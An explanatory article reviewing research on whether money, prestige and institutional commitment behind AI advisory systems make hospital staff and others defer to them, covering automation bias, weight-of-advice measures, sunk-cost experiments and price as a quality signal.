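# Does heavy investment in AI advisory systems make people less willing to overrule them?

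## What does it mean to overrule an AI adviser, and how is willingness to do so measured?

Hospitals, banks, airlines and other organisations increasingly give their staff an AI adviser, a system that recommends a decision which a person may accept, change or reject. A person overrules the system when they have the authority to decide against its recommendation and do so. Organisations give people that authority partly because the systems make mistakes and someone has to catch them. This safeguard works only if people use it, and the money, prestige and institutional commitment invested in an AI adviser might make them defer to it more than its accuracy warrants.

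Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reported in early 2026 on such a decision by Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada. An elderly woman arrived at the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Protocol called for immediate intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, which meant that her kidneys were failing and the fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert, but he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

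Strictly speaking, the physician overruled the system, having the authority to change the treatment, but would not have done so without Hart's refusal. The case also shows how hard it is to attribute deference to investment. Scientific American does not report the system's price, and a protocol that requires fluids to be ordered after every sepsis alert would have led to the same instruction even if the software had been free.

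### Who invests and who decides

The most obvious kind of investment is money, and the organisation pays it. Frontline staff may feel the cost indirectly. In November 2025, members of the New York State Nurses Association told city councillors that large private hospitals were spending heavily on AI projects while their units stayed short of nurses. But a bedside nurse did not buy the system and may not know what it cost.

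Prestige belongs to the system's maker and to the executives who announced it. When UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, introduced a chest sensor called BioButton in 2023, it called the device "transformational". Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, felt that colleagues who asked questions about it came across as resistant to technology. The hospital still dropped the device after a pilot of about a year because its alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitors.

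Institutional commitment is an organisation's stake in a system, which shows in the contracts, targets, public claims, workflows and careers tied to it. Managers hold most of that stake because they would have to explain a reversal, while other staff do the daily work. At a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, for example, policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse there, estimates that about half of the alerts are false alarms.

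The person who decides whether to overrule the system is therefore rarely the person who paid for it, which limits the psychological explanations that can apply. The sunk-cost effect means letting unrecoverable money, time or effort influence a present choice. Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing course of action because one is responsible for having chosen it. Both apply much better to the executive who signed the contract than to the nurse. Price can also act as a signal, since anyone who knows that a product is expensive may infer that it is probably good. In experiments where people buy advice with their own money, the payer and the decider are the same person, which is seldom true in a hospital. Executives' commitment can still affect the nurse in other ways, such as through a fixed workflow or a personal penalty for overruling.

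### Naming the errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking other available information. It can lead to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on automated advice that is wrong, as Hart would have done by giving the fluids, if his reading of the patient was correct. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a nurse watches a quiet screen while the patient gets worse.

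Over-reliance is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish over-reliance from trust because reliance is an action and trust is a state of mind. Over-reliance can also occur without automation bias, as when a doctor checks all the available information, reasons carefully, and still accepts a wrong recommendation.

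*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that researchers disagree about how to score over-reliance. Suppose a doctor's first diagnosis is wrong, the system's advice is wrong too, and the doctor ends with a wrong diagnosis. The traditional scoring counts this as over-reliance. A scoring that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 leaves the case out, because the doctor and the system may have agreed from the start. It covers only disagreements, measuring how often people who began wrong switch to correct advice and how often people who began right keep their answer despite wrong advice. The second count is the closest this literature has to a measure of justified overruling. It requires a first decision made before the advice appears, which 20 of the 22 experiments collected. It also requires a known right answer, which is easy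 to arrange in a laboratory but often missing in a hospital. Because 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, the measure has mostly described people with no professional stake in the decision.

### Measuring how far advice moves an estimate

When the decision is a number, people can go part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then use the weight of advice, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate moves:

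weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a bridge opened in 1960, an adviser suggests 1980, and the person settles on 1975. The estimate has moved 15 of the 20 years toward the adviser's, so the weight given to the advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

The right weight depends on how good the adviser is. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, give 0.5 as the usual benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen person, because averaging two equally good guesses tends to cancel some of the error in each. People typically move only 30 to 35 per cent of the way towards the advice. The benchmark is higher for a better adviser. If both estimates are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weight is the variance (average squared error) of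 one's own estimate divided by the sum of the two variances. An adviser whose typical error is half as large as one's own has a quarter of the variance, so the best weight is 1 ÷ 1.25, or 0.8. The weight of 0.75 in the bridge example is therefore too high for a randomly chosen person's guess and slightly too low for that adviser's.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Many workplace decisions are yes or no, and the easiest figure for an organisation to collect is the override rate, the share of recommendations that staff reject. A low rate alone can't show whether staff are rubber-stamping recommendations or the system is good, though managers may take it as a sign of either. Raees and Papangelis make the same point about agreement and switching rates, which don't account for whether the advice was correct.

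If a system errs in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a reviewer overrules it 60 times and is right in 30 of them, the reviewer looks independent but doesn't reduce the total number of errors. The 30 correct overrulings reduce the errors to 20, but the other 30 turn correct recommendations into mistakes, which brings the total back to 50.

If the system makes E errors and the reviewer overrules it rightly r times and wrongly w times, E − r + w errors remain after review. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only when r is larger than w. If the errors corrected and the errors introduced are equally harmful, more than half of all overrulings must be right for review to reduce harm. More generally, if a right overruling prevents harm S and a wrong one causes harm L, overruling reduces total harm when the share of right overrulings is above L ÷ (S + L). When S is nine times L, the break-even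 share is one in ten.

The condition gets harder to meet as systems improve. The reviewer in the example caught 60 per cent of the system's errors and wrongly rejected about 3 per cent of its correct recommendations (30 out of 950). The table applies the same two rates to a worse system and a better one.

| System's errors per 1,000 cases | Right overrulings | Wrong overrulings | Errors after review |
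|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 25 | 105 |
| 50 | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| 10 | 6 | 31 | 35 |

With the poor system this reviewer nearly halves the errors. With the best one the same reviewer more than triples them, because there are so few mistakes left to find and so many correct answers to spoil. (The assumption that the two rates stay fixed is a strong one. The last errors of a good system might be subtle, or they might be absurd and easy to spot.)

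The override rate falls from 14.5 per cent to 3.7 per cent down the table, although the reviewer's habits have not changed. Expensive systems may well be more accurate than cheap ones, in which case staff would overrule them less often even if the expense itself did not impress them. A fair test of investment's effect has to hold the quality of the advice fixed and vary only what people believe about its cost or standing.

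In practice, overruling an AI adviser can improve or worsen results. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, describes managers whose overrides served other aims and reduced the gains from prediction, and loan evaluators who did better by correcting bad recommendations.

### Aversion and appreciation

To judge whether investment makes people defer more, we need to know how they treat algorithmic advice when they haven't invested in it. The findings of two well-known papers on this seem to be opposite.

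Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies in which people chose whether to tie a bonus to the forecasts of a statistical model or a human. In the first, 361 participants played a business school's admissions officer and predicted how well real applicants had done. Some first watched the model make 15 forecasts and saw the true results, some made 15 forecasts themselves, some did both, and some did neither. Each then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine the bonus for ten further applicants. Those who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, chose it less often. Across the five studies, 83 per cent of the people who saw both forecasters saw the model do better, yet the people who saw both were still among the least likely to choose it. Watching the model lowered confidence in it, but watching the human make larger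 mistakes did not consistently lower confidence in the human.

Logg and colleagues tested advice that had no track record. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, all received the same advice of "163 pounds", which was almost exactly right, and then guessed again. Participants who believed that the advice came from an algorithm gave the advice a weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 for those who believed that it came from other people. The same pattern appeared in forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction. The 119 researchers whom the team asked to predict the attraction result expected the opposite.

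The two findings conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Logg and colleagues point out that others often cite the 2015 paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, although its participants mostly preferred the model until they had seen it perform. They also found that their own effect weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and that national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest that some reversals arise because in some studies researchers asked people which source they prefer, while in others they measured how far people move towards advice.

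Later reviews support neither a general aversion to AI nor a general appreciation of it. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) describes a meta-analysis by Qin, Lu and colleagues of 163 studies, in which people preferred AI only when they thought it more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from consumer research and found a small average aversion, with a standardised difference of −0.21 (0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large). The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. The part of the original finding that people judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a human's has held up better, and Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler observed it again in research with 1,199 participants.

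None of this work measured the effect of investment. Dietvorst and colleagues told all their participants that the model was sophisticated and the product of "thoughtful analysts", so they could not test whether even this mildly prestigious description had an effect. A reasonable guess from the two papers is that a costly or famous system would have most influence before its users have seen it fail.

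### When trust and behaviour part

Stated trust can be a poor measure of deference, as a recent experiment on charitable giving shows. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) offered participants a lottery ticket with a £97 prize and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Before the final decision, participants either discussed it in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or had no discussion. People rated the AI adviser as far more trustworthy than the human one (a standardised difference of 0.92) and its advice as more convincing (0.91). Yet average donations were £25.8 after AI advice, £28.3 after human advice and £30.4 after none, and these differences were not statistically significant.

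The result is weaker evidence about overruling than it appears. Advisers who named a sum suggested nearly the same one, £36.7 on average from the AI and £35.9 from the humans, so even complete obedience to either would have produced similar donations. The AI also affirmed what the person already meant to do in 87 per cent of the conversations, which left little to overrule. And because a donation has no correct amount, nobody could over-rely in the strict sense. The experiment does show that stated trust in two advisers can differ greatly with no detectable difference in how people act. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) reports a compatible result in forecasting, where the source people said they preferred did not predict whether or how they used its advice.

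People can also follow an AI adviser when they don't trust its advice. Beebe, the UC Davis nurse, once drew a patient's blood in response to a sepsis alert she believed was mistaken, according to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review. The test came back negative. Beebe said, "I just have to do it," but the hospital said that its protocol recommended the test without requiring it, and that its physicians and nurses made the final decision.

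## Does paying for advice make people follow it more?

Researchers can test directly whether investment increases deference by charging people for advice and seeing whether they follow it more closely than free advice of the same quality. Several teams have run roughly this experiment, usually with fees of a few dollars or less. Most of the advice came from people, though participants in one recent study also paid for forecasts made by an algorithm.

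### Why a fee might matter

The sunk-cost effect counts as a mistake because unrecoverable money is gone whichever option one picks. In 1980 the economist Richard Thaler gave the example of a family deciding whether to drive through a snowstorm to a basketball game. He expected them to be more likely to go if they had paid $40 for the tickets than if the tickets had been free. One explanation is that paying opens a kind of mental account, which the family can close without a loss only by seeing the game.

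*Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* (Gino, 2008) applied this reasoning to advice. Someone who has paid for an estimate can avoid the regret of wasting the fee by using the estimate. People would therefore give paid advice more weight than free advice of the same quality, and more weight still when the fee is higher.

The best-known evidence for the sunk-cost effect is a 1985 experiment in which the psychologists Arkes and Blumer gave some buyers of season theatre tickets a random discount of $2 or $7. The discounts reduced attendance, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski point out in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost* (2025) that the full price may also have suggested that the plays were better. People may likewise assume that more expensive advice is better, so a good test of sunk costs has to use prices that buyers can't take as a sign of quality.

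### Three experiments with paid advice

Gino's participants, nearly all of them students, guessed the years of events in American history, such as the founding of NATO. For each question, they then saw a guess that they knew was drawn at random from the answers of 50 earlier participants. They answered again, earning a small bonus for every answer close enough to the true date. The advisers were other students, not experts or machines, and on average they knew as much as the people they advised, so the benchmark weight of 0.5 applies.

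| How people came to pay | Fee | Weight when paid | Weight when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| They chose to (73 people) | $4 | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| They had no choice (88 people) | $4 | 0.62 | 0.42 |
| A coin toss decided (36 of 84 people took advice) | $2 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| A coin toss decided (44 of 84 people took advice) | $1 | 0.51 | 0.38 |

In the first experiment, Gino offered each person free advice on one set of 15 questions and advice for $4 on another set. Sixty-nine of the 73 people accepted the free advice, but only 41 bought the paid advice. People who buy advice may be the ones who feel they need help, so she also compared how the 41 buyers used each kind. They gave a weight of about 0.41 to the free advice and 0.73 to the advice they had bought, so the difference can't be explained by buyers following all advice more than other people do. Buyers might still have felt less sure about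 the questions for which advice cost money. To check, she had asked people for a range of years that they were 90 per cent sure contained the true date. Among answers with equally wide ranges, paying still added about 0.25 to the weight.

In the second experiment, participants couldn't choose whether to pay. Everyone received advice on both sets of questions and had to pay $4 for the advice on one set. The gap between paid and free advice was still 0.20. This is closer to the position of an employee, who doesn't choose what the employer buys, although participants still paid out of their own earnings. As in the first experiment, one weakness is that each person received both free and paid advice and could have guessed the purpose of the comparison.

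The third experiment, in which a coin toss decided who paid, has the strongest design. Gino recruited 168 people and told half of them that advice might cost $2 and the other half that it might cost $1. The 80 who wanted it had to accept the toss, paying on heads and getting it free on tails. Everyone in a price group had agreed to the same gamble, so those who paid and those who didn't should have differed only by luck. Because the toss was random, having to pay also gave people no information about the quality of the advice. The weight people gave the advice had almost no correlation with their ratings of its accuracy or with their answers to a questionnaire about regretting the purchase. Gino concluded that the sunk-cost effect was the most likely explanation.

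The evidence that a larger fee has a larger effect is much weaker. People who paid $2 gave the advice more weight than those who paid $1, but different people had opted in at the two prices. Among those who got the advice free, the $2 group also gave it more weight than the $1 group (0.47 against 0.38). Paying added 0.18 to the weight at $2 and 0.13 at $1, and this difference was not statistically significant. Only 13 people in the $2 group got free advice.

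Some of the statistics are also weaker than they look. Many of the tests treat questions, not people, as the sample. They compare the average weights on 30 questions when the advice was free with those on the same questions when it cost money. Such a test can show that the pattern held across questions, but not that it held across people. The second experiment includes a test across people (p = 0.014), but its degrees of freedom, which depend on the sample size, imply that it used only about 20 of the 88 participants. Presumably the analysis dropped anyone whose first guess had ever matched the advice exactly, since the weight is then undefined. Analyses of all the individual answers in the first and third experiments do agree with the main result.

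Whether following advice more closely was harmful over-reliance depends on how much weight people gave the advice to begin with. When two people's errors are independent and equally large, giving the other person's estimate a weight of w makes the average squared error proportional to w² + (1 − w)², which is lowest when w is 0.5. If everyone had used the average weight, the increase from 0.46 to 0.72 in the first experiment would have raised that error by about 19 per cent, and the increase from 0.42 to 0.62 in the second by only 3 per cent. The $1 fee in the third would have lowered it by about 5 per cent, because people who got the advice free were giving it too little weight.

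Another reason for caution is that Harvard Business School, where Gino later worked, investigated her research and concluded that she had committed misconduct. Harvard revoked her tenure in May 2025 (Lee, Mao and Paulus, *Harvard Revokes Tenure From Francesca Gino*). She denies any misconduct (Byrne, 2025, *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*). In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for Harvard on all eight claims in her lawsuit, but according to Chavez (2026), in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*, the ruling did not settle whether she had committed misconduct. She has asked the judge to reconsider one of the claims.

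*Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026) dates the papers at issue to 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so the paper on paid advice is not one of them, but that doesn't confirm its data. Gino is the only author, so no co-author can vouch for the data. She has also posted no statement about the paper on *Paper #136* from Many Co-Authors, a project that tracks where the data behind her papers came from. The paid-advice effect therefore needs support from data that other people collected.

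### Paying experts and paying for an algorithm

Gino describes two earlier studies that offer some support. In 2004 Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal asked people to estimate the prices of backpacks with an expert's help, and let them share their potential reward with the expert. Committing money to the expert made people use the advice more and estimate more accurately. In 2006 Patt, Bowles and Cash found that paying an expert in advance made the advice more credible and influential. But the advisers in both studies were experts, so people may have taken the payment as a sign of quality. The better estimates in the backpack study also suggest that people had good reason to rely on the advice more.

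Evidence about paying for a machine's advice is scarcer. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 84 experiments on algorithm aversion, all with free advice, and mention only one earlier study related to the cost of automated advice (Sutherland and colleagues, 2016). In their first experiment, 311 students in Osaka saw graphs of a year of closing share prices for an unnamed company and predicted the price 30 days later. After ten forecasts, they went through the same ten graphs again and could buy advice. Depending on the session, the advice came from a machine-learning algorithm, the average forecast of 198 professional analysts, or the average forecast of 233 other students.

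Before the second round, each student stated the most they would pay for a piece of advice, from 0 to 10 points. A computer then drew a random price for each question. If the student's maximum was at least as high as the price, the student received the advice and paid the drawn price. Otherwise the student got no advice and paid nothing. This procedure gives people no reason to misstate their maximum, because it affects whether they buy the advice but not the price they pay.

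The students would pay an average of 4.97 points for the algorithm's advice, 4.21 for the analysts' and 3.02 for other students'. They gave the algorithm's and the analysts' advice a weight of about 0.8, and other students' advice a weight of 0.57. Yet the algorithm's forecasts were the least accurate of the three. Students who received one improved their score by an average of 0.07 points out of 20, compared with 0.50 without one. A weight of 0.8 was far too high for the algorithm's forecasts, though nobody had told the students how accurate they were.

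Willingness to pay did not predict how much weight students gave to advice from any of the sources. This is not evidence against the sunk-cost effect, which depends on the price paid. Willingness to pay mainly reflects how good someone expects the advice to be. Suppose two students would each pay up to 8 points, and the computer draws a price of 1 for one of them and 7 for the other. They value the advice equally, but the sunk-cost effect predicts that the student who paid 7 will follow it more closely.

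In an earlier analysis of this experiment, the team tested the effect of the drawn price while holding willingness to pay constant. This adjustment was needed because only people with a high maximum ever pay a high price. The price had no detectable effect for any of the sources. For the algorithm, each extra point changed the weight by −0.003 (standard error 0.004), so paying the highest price rather than the lowest is unlikely to have raised the weight by more than about 0.05. The estimates for the analysts and the other students are less precise, and an increase of roughly 0.15 remains possible.

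This is the most direct evidence on whether the price of an algorithm's advice changes how closely people follow it, and it suggests that the price made little or no difference. But the sums were tiny. A point was worth 6 yen, so the highest possible price was 60 yen, or about 40 US cents, and each purchase had only a one-in-four chance of counting towards the student's final pay. Everyone who received advice also paid something for it, so the experiment would have missed any effect that depends on whether people pay at all rather than on how much they pay.

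Hanaki and colleagues then ran a second experiment in which 201 people could buy advice from the algorithm or the analysts in each of 20 rounds. They stated the most they would pay each time, and saw after each round how well the advice had done. A point was now worth 60 yen, but each purchase had only a one-in-40 chance of counting, so the expected cost of the most expensive advice was still 15 yen. A detailed description of the algorithm or the analysts did not significantly change what people would pay or how closely they followed the advice.

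In the second experiment, willingness to pay did predict reliance on the algorithm, though not on the analysts. Each extra point people were willing to pay went with 0.03 to 0.06 more weight on the algorithm's advice, depending on what else the researchers took into account. The simplest explanation is that people who expected more from the algorithm both offered more for its advice and followed it more. Sunk costs could have contributed, since people with a higher maximum also pay more on average, but the published analysis doesn't include the drawn price. People also gave the algorithm's advice less weight the more often they had already bought it, by about 0.04 for each earlier purchase. This is only a correlation, because people chose how often to buy, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if past spending made people defer more as it added up.

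The participants also kept paying more for advice than they gained from it, even after many rounds of feedback on its costs and benefits. Buying too much advice and following it too closely are separate mistakes, so an organisation could easily overpay for an AI adviser even if its staff defer to it no more than they would to a cheap one.

### How reliable is the sunk-cost effect?

Larger and better-controlled studies have found a much weaker sunk-cost effect than Gino's results suggest. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues sold 1,806 people a ticket to a task of counting zeros. Buyers knew in advance that the price would be $0.50, $1.50 or $2.50, but learned which one only after buying, so the price could not act as a signal. If people try to get their money's worth, those who paid more should have kept counting longer. Paying $2 more added 1.1 minutes (0.09 standard deviations) to an average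 of about 14, and the result was borderline even on a one-sided test (p = 0.054).

For comparison, the effect of paying in Gino's coin-toss experiment works out at nearly 0.8 standard deviations. The two studies measure different outcomes, and the weight people give advice may be unusually sensitive to a fee, but it would be surprising if $1 or $2 influenced it more than eight times as much as the minutes people spend counting.

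The same team also tested time as a sunk cost. They used a browser extension to vary how long people had to watch an advert before they could skip to a YouTube video. Across 11,328 videos, a longer wait had no overall effect on viewing time, partly because more people left before the video began. Earlier field trials found no sunk-cost effect on the use of water purification products, mosquito nets or tutoring, though one in Ecuador found better attendance at schools where pupils had to pay for their uniforms. Negrini and colleagues (2022) reported that a higher upfront cost led to less commitment.

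Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues offer a model that might explain some of this inconsistency. Suppose someone bought a product at price p, and using it for time t brings a benefit f(t) but takes time and effort valued at c(t). Someone who ignores sunk costs maximises f(t) − p − c(t). Since p does not depend on t, it does not affect how long they use the product. They stop when the benefit of another minute no longer exceeds the value of the time and effort it takes, at f′(t) = c′(t).

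Now suppose that the person compares f(t) − p with a target, such as breaking even, and that falling short by a dollar hurts λ times as much as beating the target by a dollar pleases, where λ > 1. While below the target, the person values each extra bit of benefit λ times as much, and so uses the product for longer, until λf′(t) = c′(t). But a change in price affects behaviour only if it moves the person towards or across the target. Someone well above the target, or too far below to reach it, does not respond to paying a little more.

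On Gino's account, the pressure to use something should keep growing with the amount spent, even at large sums. But on this model, a company that has spent $50 million on an AI adviser with little to show for it is already so far below its target that spending another $50 million would not make it more eager to use the system. The experiment with 1,806 people could not determine whether losses matter more than gains in this way, so the model remains only a possibility.

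### When someone else pays

Participants in the fee experiments paid with money they could otherwise have kept, unlike most staff who use an AI adviser at work. *Ignoring Good Advice* (Ronayne and Sgroi, 2018) is somewhat closer to the situation of such staff, because the researchers, rather than the person taking the advice, paid the adviser.

In one study, 1,503 people guessed ten coin tosses and answered ten questions from an IQ test. Each person then learned their own score and that of an adviser, an earlier participant who had done well. They could submit the adviser's answers instead of their own. A higher score meant a better chance of winning a bonus, so anyone who scored lower than the adviser should have switched. People turned down good advice about a quarter of the time. They accepted it 5.5 percentage points less often when they learned that the adviser had received $100 rather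 than $0.50. They knew exactly how good the advice was, so the payment could not change their view of its quality.

The researchers attribute part of this to envy. In the $0.50 group, people who scored high on an envy questionnaire were more likely to take good advice, perhaps because they wanted to catch up. In the $100 group, that tendency disappeared. Few people are likely to envy software, so the result may not carry over to an AI adviser, although staff might resent what their employer spends on one. Still, the result shows that spending more on advice can make people less willing to use it.

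Ronayne and Sgroi also measured how prone each person was to the sunk-cost fallacy. The most susceptible people took good advice less often than the least susceptible, by an estimated 21 percentage points for the coin tosses and 16 for the IQ questions. The researchers suggest that people resist giving up answers they have worked to produce. This is a correlation, but it complicates the argument that investing in AI makes people less willing to overrule it. A radiologist who has spent ten minutes on a scan before seeing the AI's opinion has also invested effort in their own diagnosis. The employer's spending on the AI may make the radiologist more likely to follow its advice, while that effort may make them less likely to.

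The form of the decision also matters. In the fee experiments people could move part of the way towards the advice, whereas overruling is usually a yes-or-no choice, and Gino left such choices for later research. Suppose a loan officer estimates an applicant's risk of default at 4 per cent, the system's estimate is 14 per cent, and the bank refuses anyone above 10 per cent. If the officer gives the advice a weight of 0.42, the revised estimate is 8.2 per cent and the officer approves the loan. With a weight of 0.62, it is 10.2 per cent and the officer refuses. If the system's estimate had been 12 per cent, the officer would have approved the loan with either weight. Even a real effect on the weight of advice would therefore change only decisions that were already close.

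The fee experiments are most relevant to people who buy their own advice, such as a private investor with a forecasting subscription or a doctor who owns the practice. An employee who overrules an expensive system loses none of the purchase price, however large it is, so a few dollars of one's own money are a poor stand-in for an employer's millions. Employees do invest their own time in training and adapting to a new system, and that time could act as a sunk cost. The YouTube experiment doesn't support this idea, but a few extra seconds of advertising are hardly comparable to weeks of training.

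None of these experiments tested anyone in the position of the managers who chose the system. Those managers are more likely to be influenced by escalation of commitment than by the loss of their own money. If an employer's spending does make nurses defer more to the system, it is probably because of what managers demand of staff, not because the nurses themselves are reluctant to waste the money.

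## Do price, maker and reputation raise trust, and should they?

Staff who know or guess that an AI adviser was expensive may defer to it because they take the price as a sign of quality. Unlike the sunk-cost effect, this inference applies equally when somebody else paid, and it isn't necessarily a mistake.

### When a high price is evidence of quality

Suppose that good systems are right 90 per cent of the time and poor ones 60 per cent, and that half of all systems are good. A nurse who knows nothing else about a system should expect it to be right 75 per cent of the time. Now suppose that 60 per cent of the good systems are expensive, but only 30 per cent of the poor ones. Out of 100 good and 100 poor systems, 60 good ones and 30 poor ones are expensive. Learning that a system is expensive therefore raises the chance that it is good from 1/2 to 2/3, and its expected accuracy from 75 to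 80 per cent.

Five percentage points can be enough to change a decision. Suppose the nurse answers yes-or-no questions correctly 78 per cent of the time, yes and no are equally common, and the nurse's errors are independent of the system's. If the two disagree and nothing else distinguishes the case, the nurse should side with whichever is right more often. That means overruling the system if the nurse doesn't know its price, but following it if the nurse knows it is expensive.

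All this depends on good systems being expensive more often than poor ones. If vendors charge mainly for a famous name or for software that connects easily to hospital records, good and poor systems may be equally likely to be expensive, in which case people can't judge accuracy from the price.

Even an informative price should matter much less once people have seen how the system performs. If a good system is right in 90 per cent of cases and a poor one in 60 per cent, each right answer multiplies the odds that a system is good by 1.5, and each wrong answer multiplies them by 0.25. An expensive system starts with odds of 2 to 1. If it gets 12 of 20 cases right, the odds fall to 2 × 1.5¹² × 0.25⁸, or about 0.004, which is a chance of about 0.4 per cent.

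| Record over 20 cases | Chance an expensive system is good | Chance a cheap system is good | Expected accuracy, expensive | Expected accuracy, cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 67% | 36% | 80% | 71% |
| 12 right | 0.4% | 0.1% | 60% | 60% |
| 15 right | 46% | 20% | 74% | 66% |
| 18 right | 99% | 98% | 90% | 89% |

The price makes almost no difference after a clearly bad or clearly good record, but it still matters after 15 right answers, because both kinds of system could plausibly produce that record.

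### Telling a signal from a sunk cost

Feedback could therefore help separate two explanations for deference. If people defer to an expensive system because they take its price as a sign of quality, they should start to treat it the same as an equally accurate cheap one as they learn how both perform. If they defer to avoid wasting money, the difference may persist, because the money has already been spent however well the system performs.

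The test is limited because people who keep deferring despite plenty of feedback may be responding to a manager's pressure or a fixed protocol rather than to sunk costs. If they keep deferring without feedback, that doesn't favour either explanation, since they had no reason to revise what they inferred from the price. A better experiment would also set the price at random, like Gino's coin toss, and tell only some participants that it was random.

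The experiments on prestige varied what people read about a system's maker, complexity or official approval, but not its price. Any conclusion about price is therefore an inference from other kinds of prestige.

### The same advice from a student and from Meta

Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, gave 42 students at an American university feedback on a practice job interview. The students first rated six of their own answers from 0 to 100 for conciseness and for anxiety. Half were then told that their interview had been analysed by a basic AI model that a graduate student had built from 150 interview transcripts. The other half were told that the model was an advanced one built by Meta AI, trained on 63 million news articles and then on more than 100 interview transcripts. In fact, no AI was involved, and trained researchers had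 scored every interview using the same method.

After seeing the scores, the students rated the same six answers again, along with six new ones. Ratings in the advanced group were closer to the system's scores (r = 0.42, where about 0.3 counts as a medium effect and 0.5 as a large one). When students changed a rating towards the system's score, those in the advanced group moved further (r = 0.44). The published ranks imply that a randomly chosen student from the advanced group moved further than one from the basic group about three times in four, compared with one time in two if the description had made no difference.

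The advanced group also reported more agreement with the written feedback (r = 0.33) and more willingness to apply it (r = 0.31). Unlike the two results based on ratings, these would not remain significant after correction for the six outcomes tested. Stated trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only 21 people in each, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

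None of these measures shows that people accepted wrong advice. The researchers who scored the interviews agreed about 82 per cent of the time and did not plant any bad scores. The students who followed the system more closely may therefore have judged their own answers more accurately. The students also had reason to expect more from the advanced model, since they had only the description to go on.

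The experiment also cannot isolate the effect of Meta's name, because the descriptions differed in the algorithm, the amount of training data and whether the system was labelled "Basic" or "Advanced". The name might even have reduced trust. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) cites earlier research in which people trusted AI from universities and research institutions more than AI from private companies.

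### Descriptions that did little

An impressive description doesn't always raise trust. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (2025), Guidi, Reina and colleagues assigned 280 Italian adults to read about the history of AI, its technical abilities, or how to make tiramisu. Participants then imagined using AI in medicine, insurance and personal relationships, and rated their trust and willingness to comply from 1 to 7. Willingness to comply averaged 4.51 after the technical text, 4.25 after the history and 4.30 after the recipe. Neither text about AI differed significantly from the recipe on this measure, and which text people read had no significant effect on trust.

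The results probably differ from those of the interview experiment partly because the texts were mostly about AI in general, whereas Chu and colleagues' students read about the particular system that was judging them. Readers also found the technical text harder to understand, rating its comprehensibility 3.2 out of 5, compared with 4.6 for the tiramisu text. And they rated imagined systems, with no actual advice to accept or reject. But even with the real advice in Hanaki and colleagues' second experiment, fuller descriptions raised neither payment nor reliance.

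The size of the gap in prestige may matter too. In *Who's the real expert here?*, participants chose a route for a military convoy with the help of a human adviser and an automated one. The descriptions varied each adviser's apparent expertise, and participants were biased towards the human unless the automated adviser seemed far more expert. A graduate student's project and a Meta product also differ greatly in prestige, whereas two commercial systems that a hospital might buy could seem similar to its staff.

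### Placebo effects of AI

People may also expect so much of anything called AI already that a better description adds little. Early evidence for this came from placebo experiments, in which people believe a system is helping them when it does nothing. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) summarises two. In one, by Kosch and colleagues, people who expected to benefit from a fake adaptive AI felt they had performed better. In the other, by Villa and colleagues, high expectations of a fake system led people to take more risks.

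Kloft and colleagues then tested whether a bad description could remove the effect. Sixty-four people saw a letter flash for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two letters it was. They believed that during half the trials an AI was adjusting the task to their stress levels, measured through electrodes on their fingers. In reality the pace was always random. One group had read that the system was "cutting-edge" and had improved performance, and the other that it was "unreliable" and had made performance worse.

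Both groups expected to do better with the AI on. They also did slightly better when they believed it was on, and a statistical model of their response times suggested they took in information faster. An online study with 95 people confirmed that the negative description didn't lower expectations.

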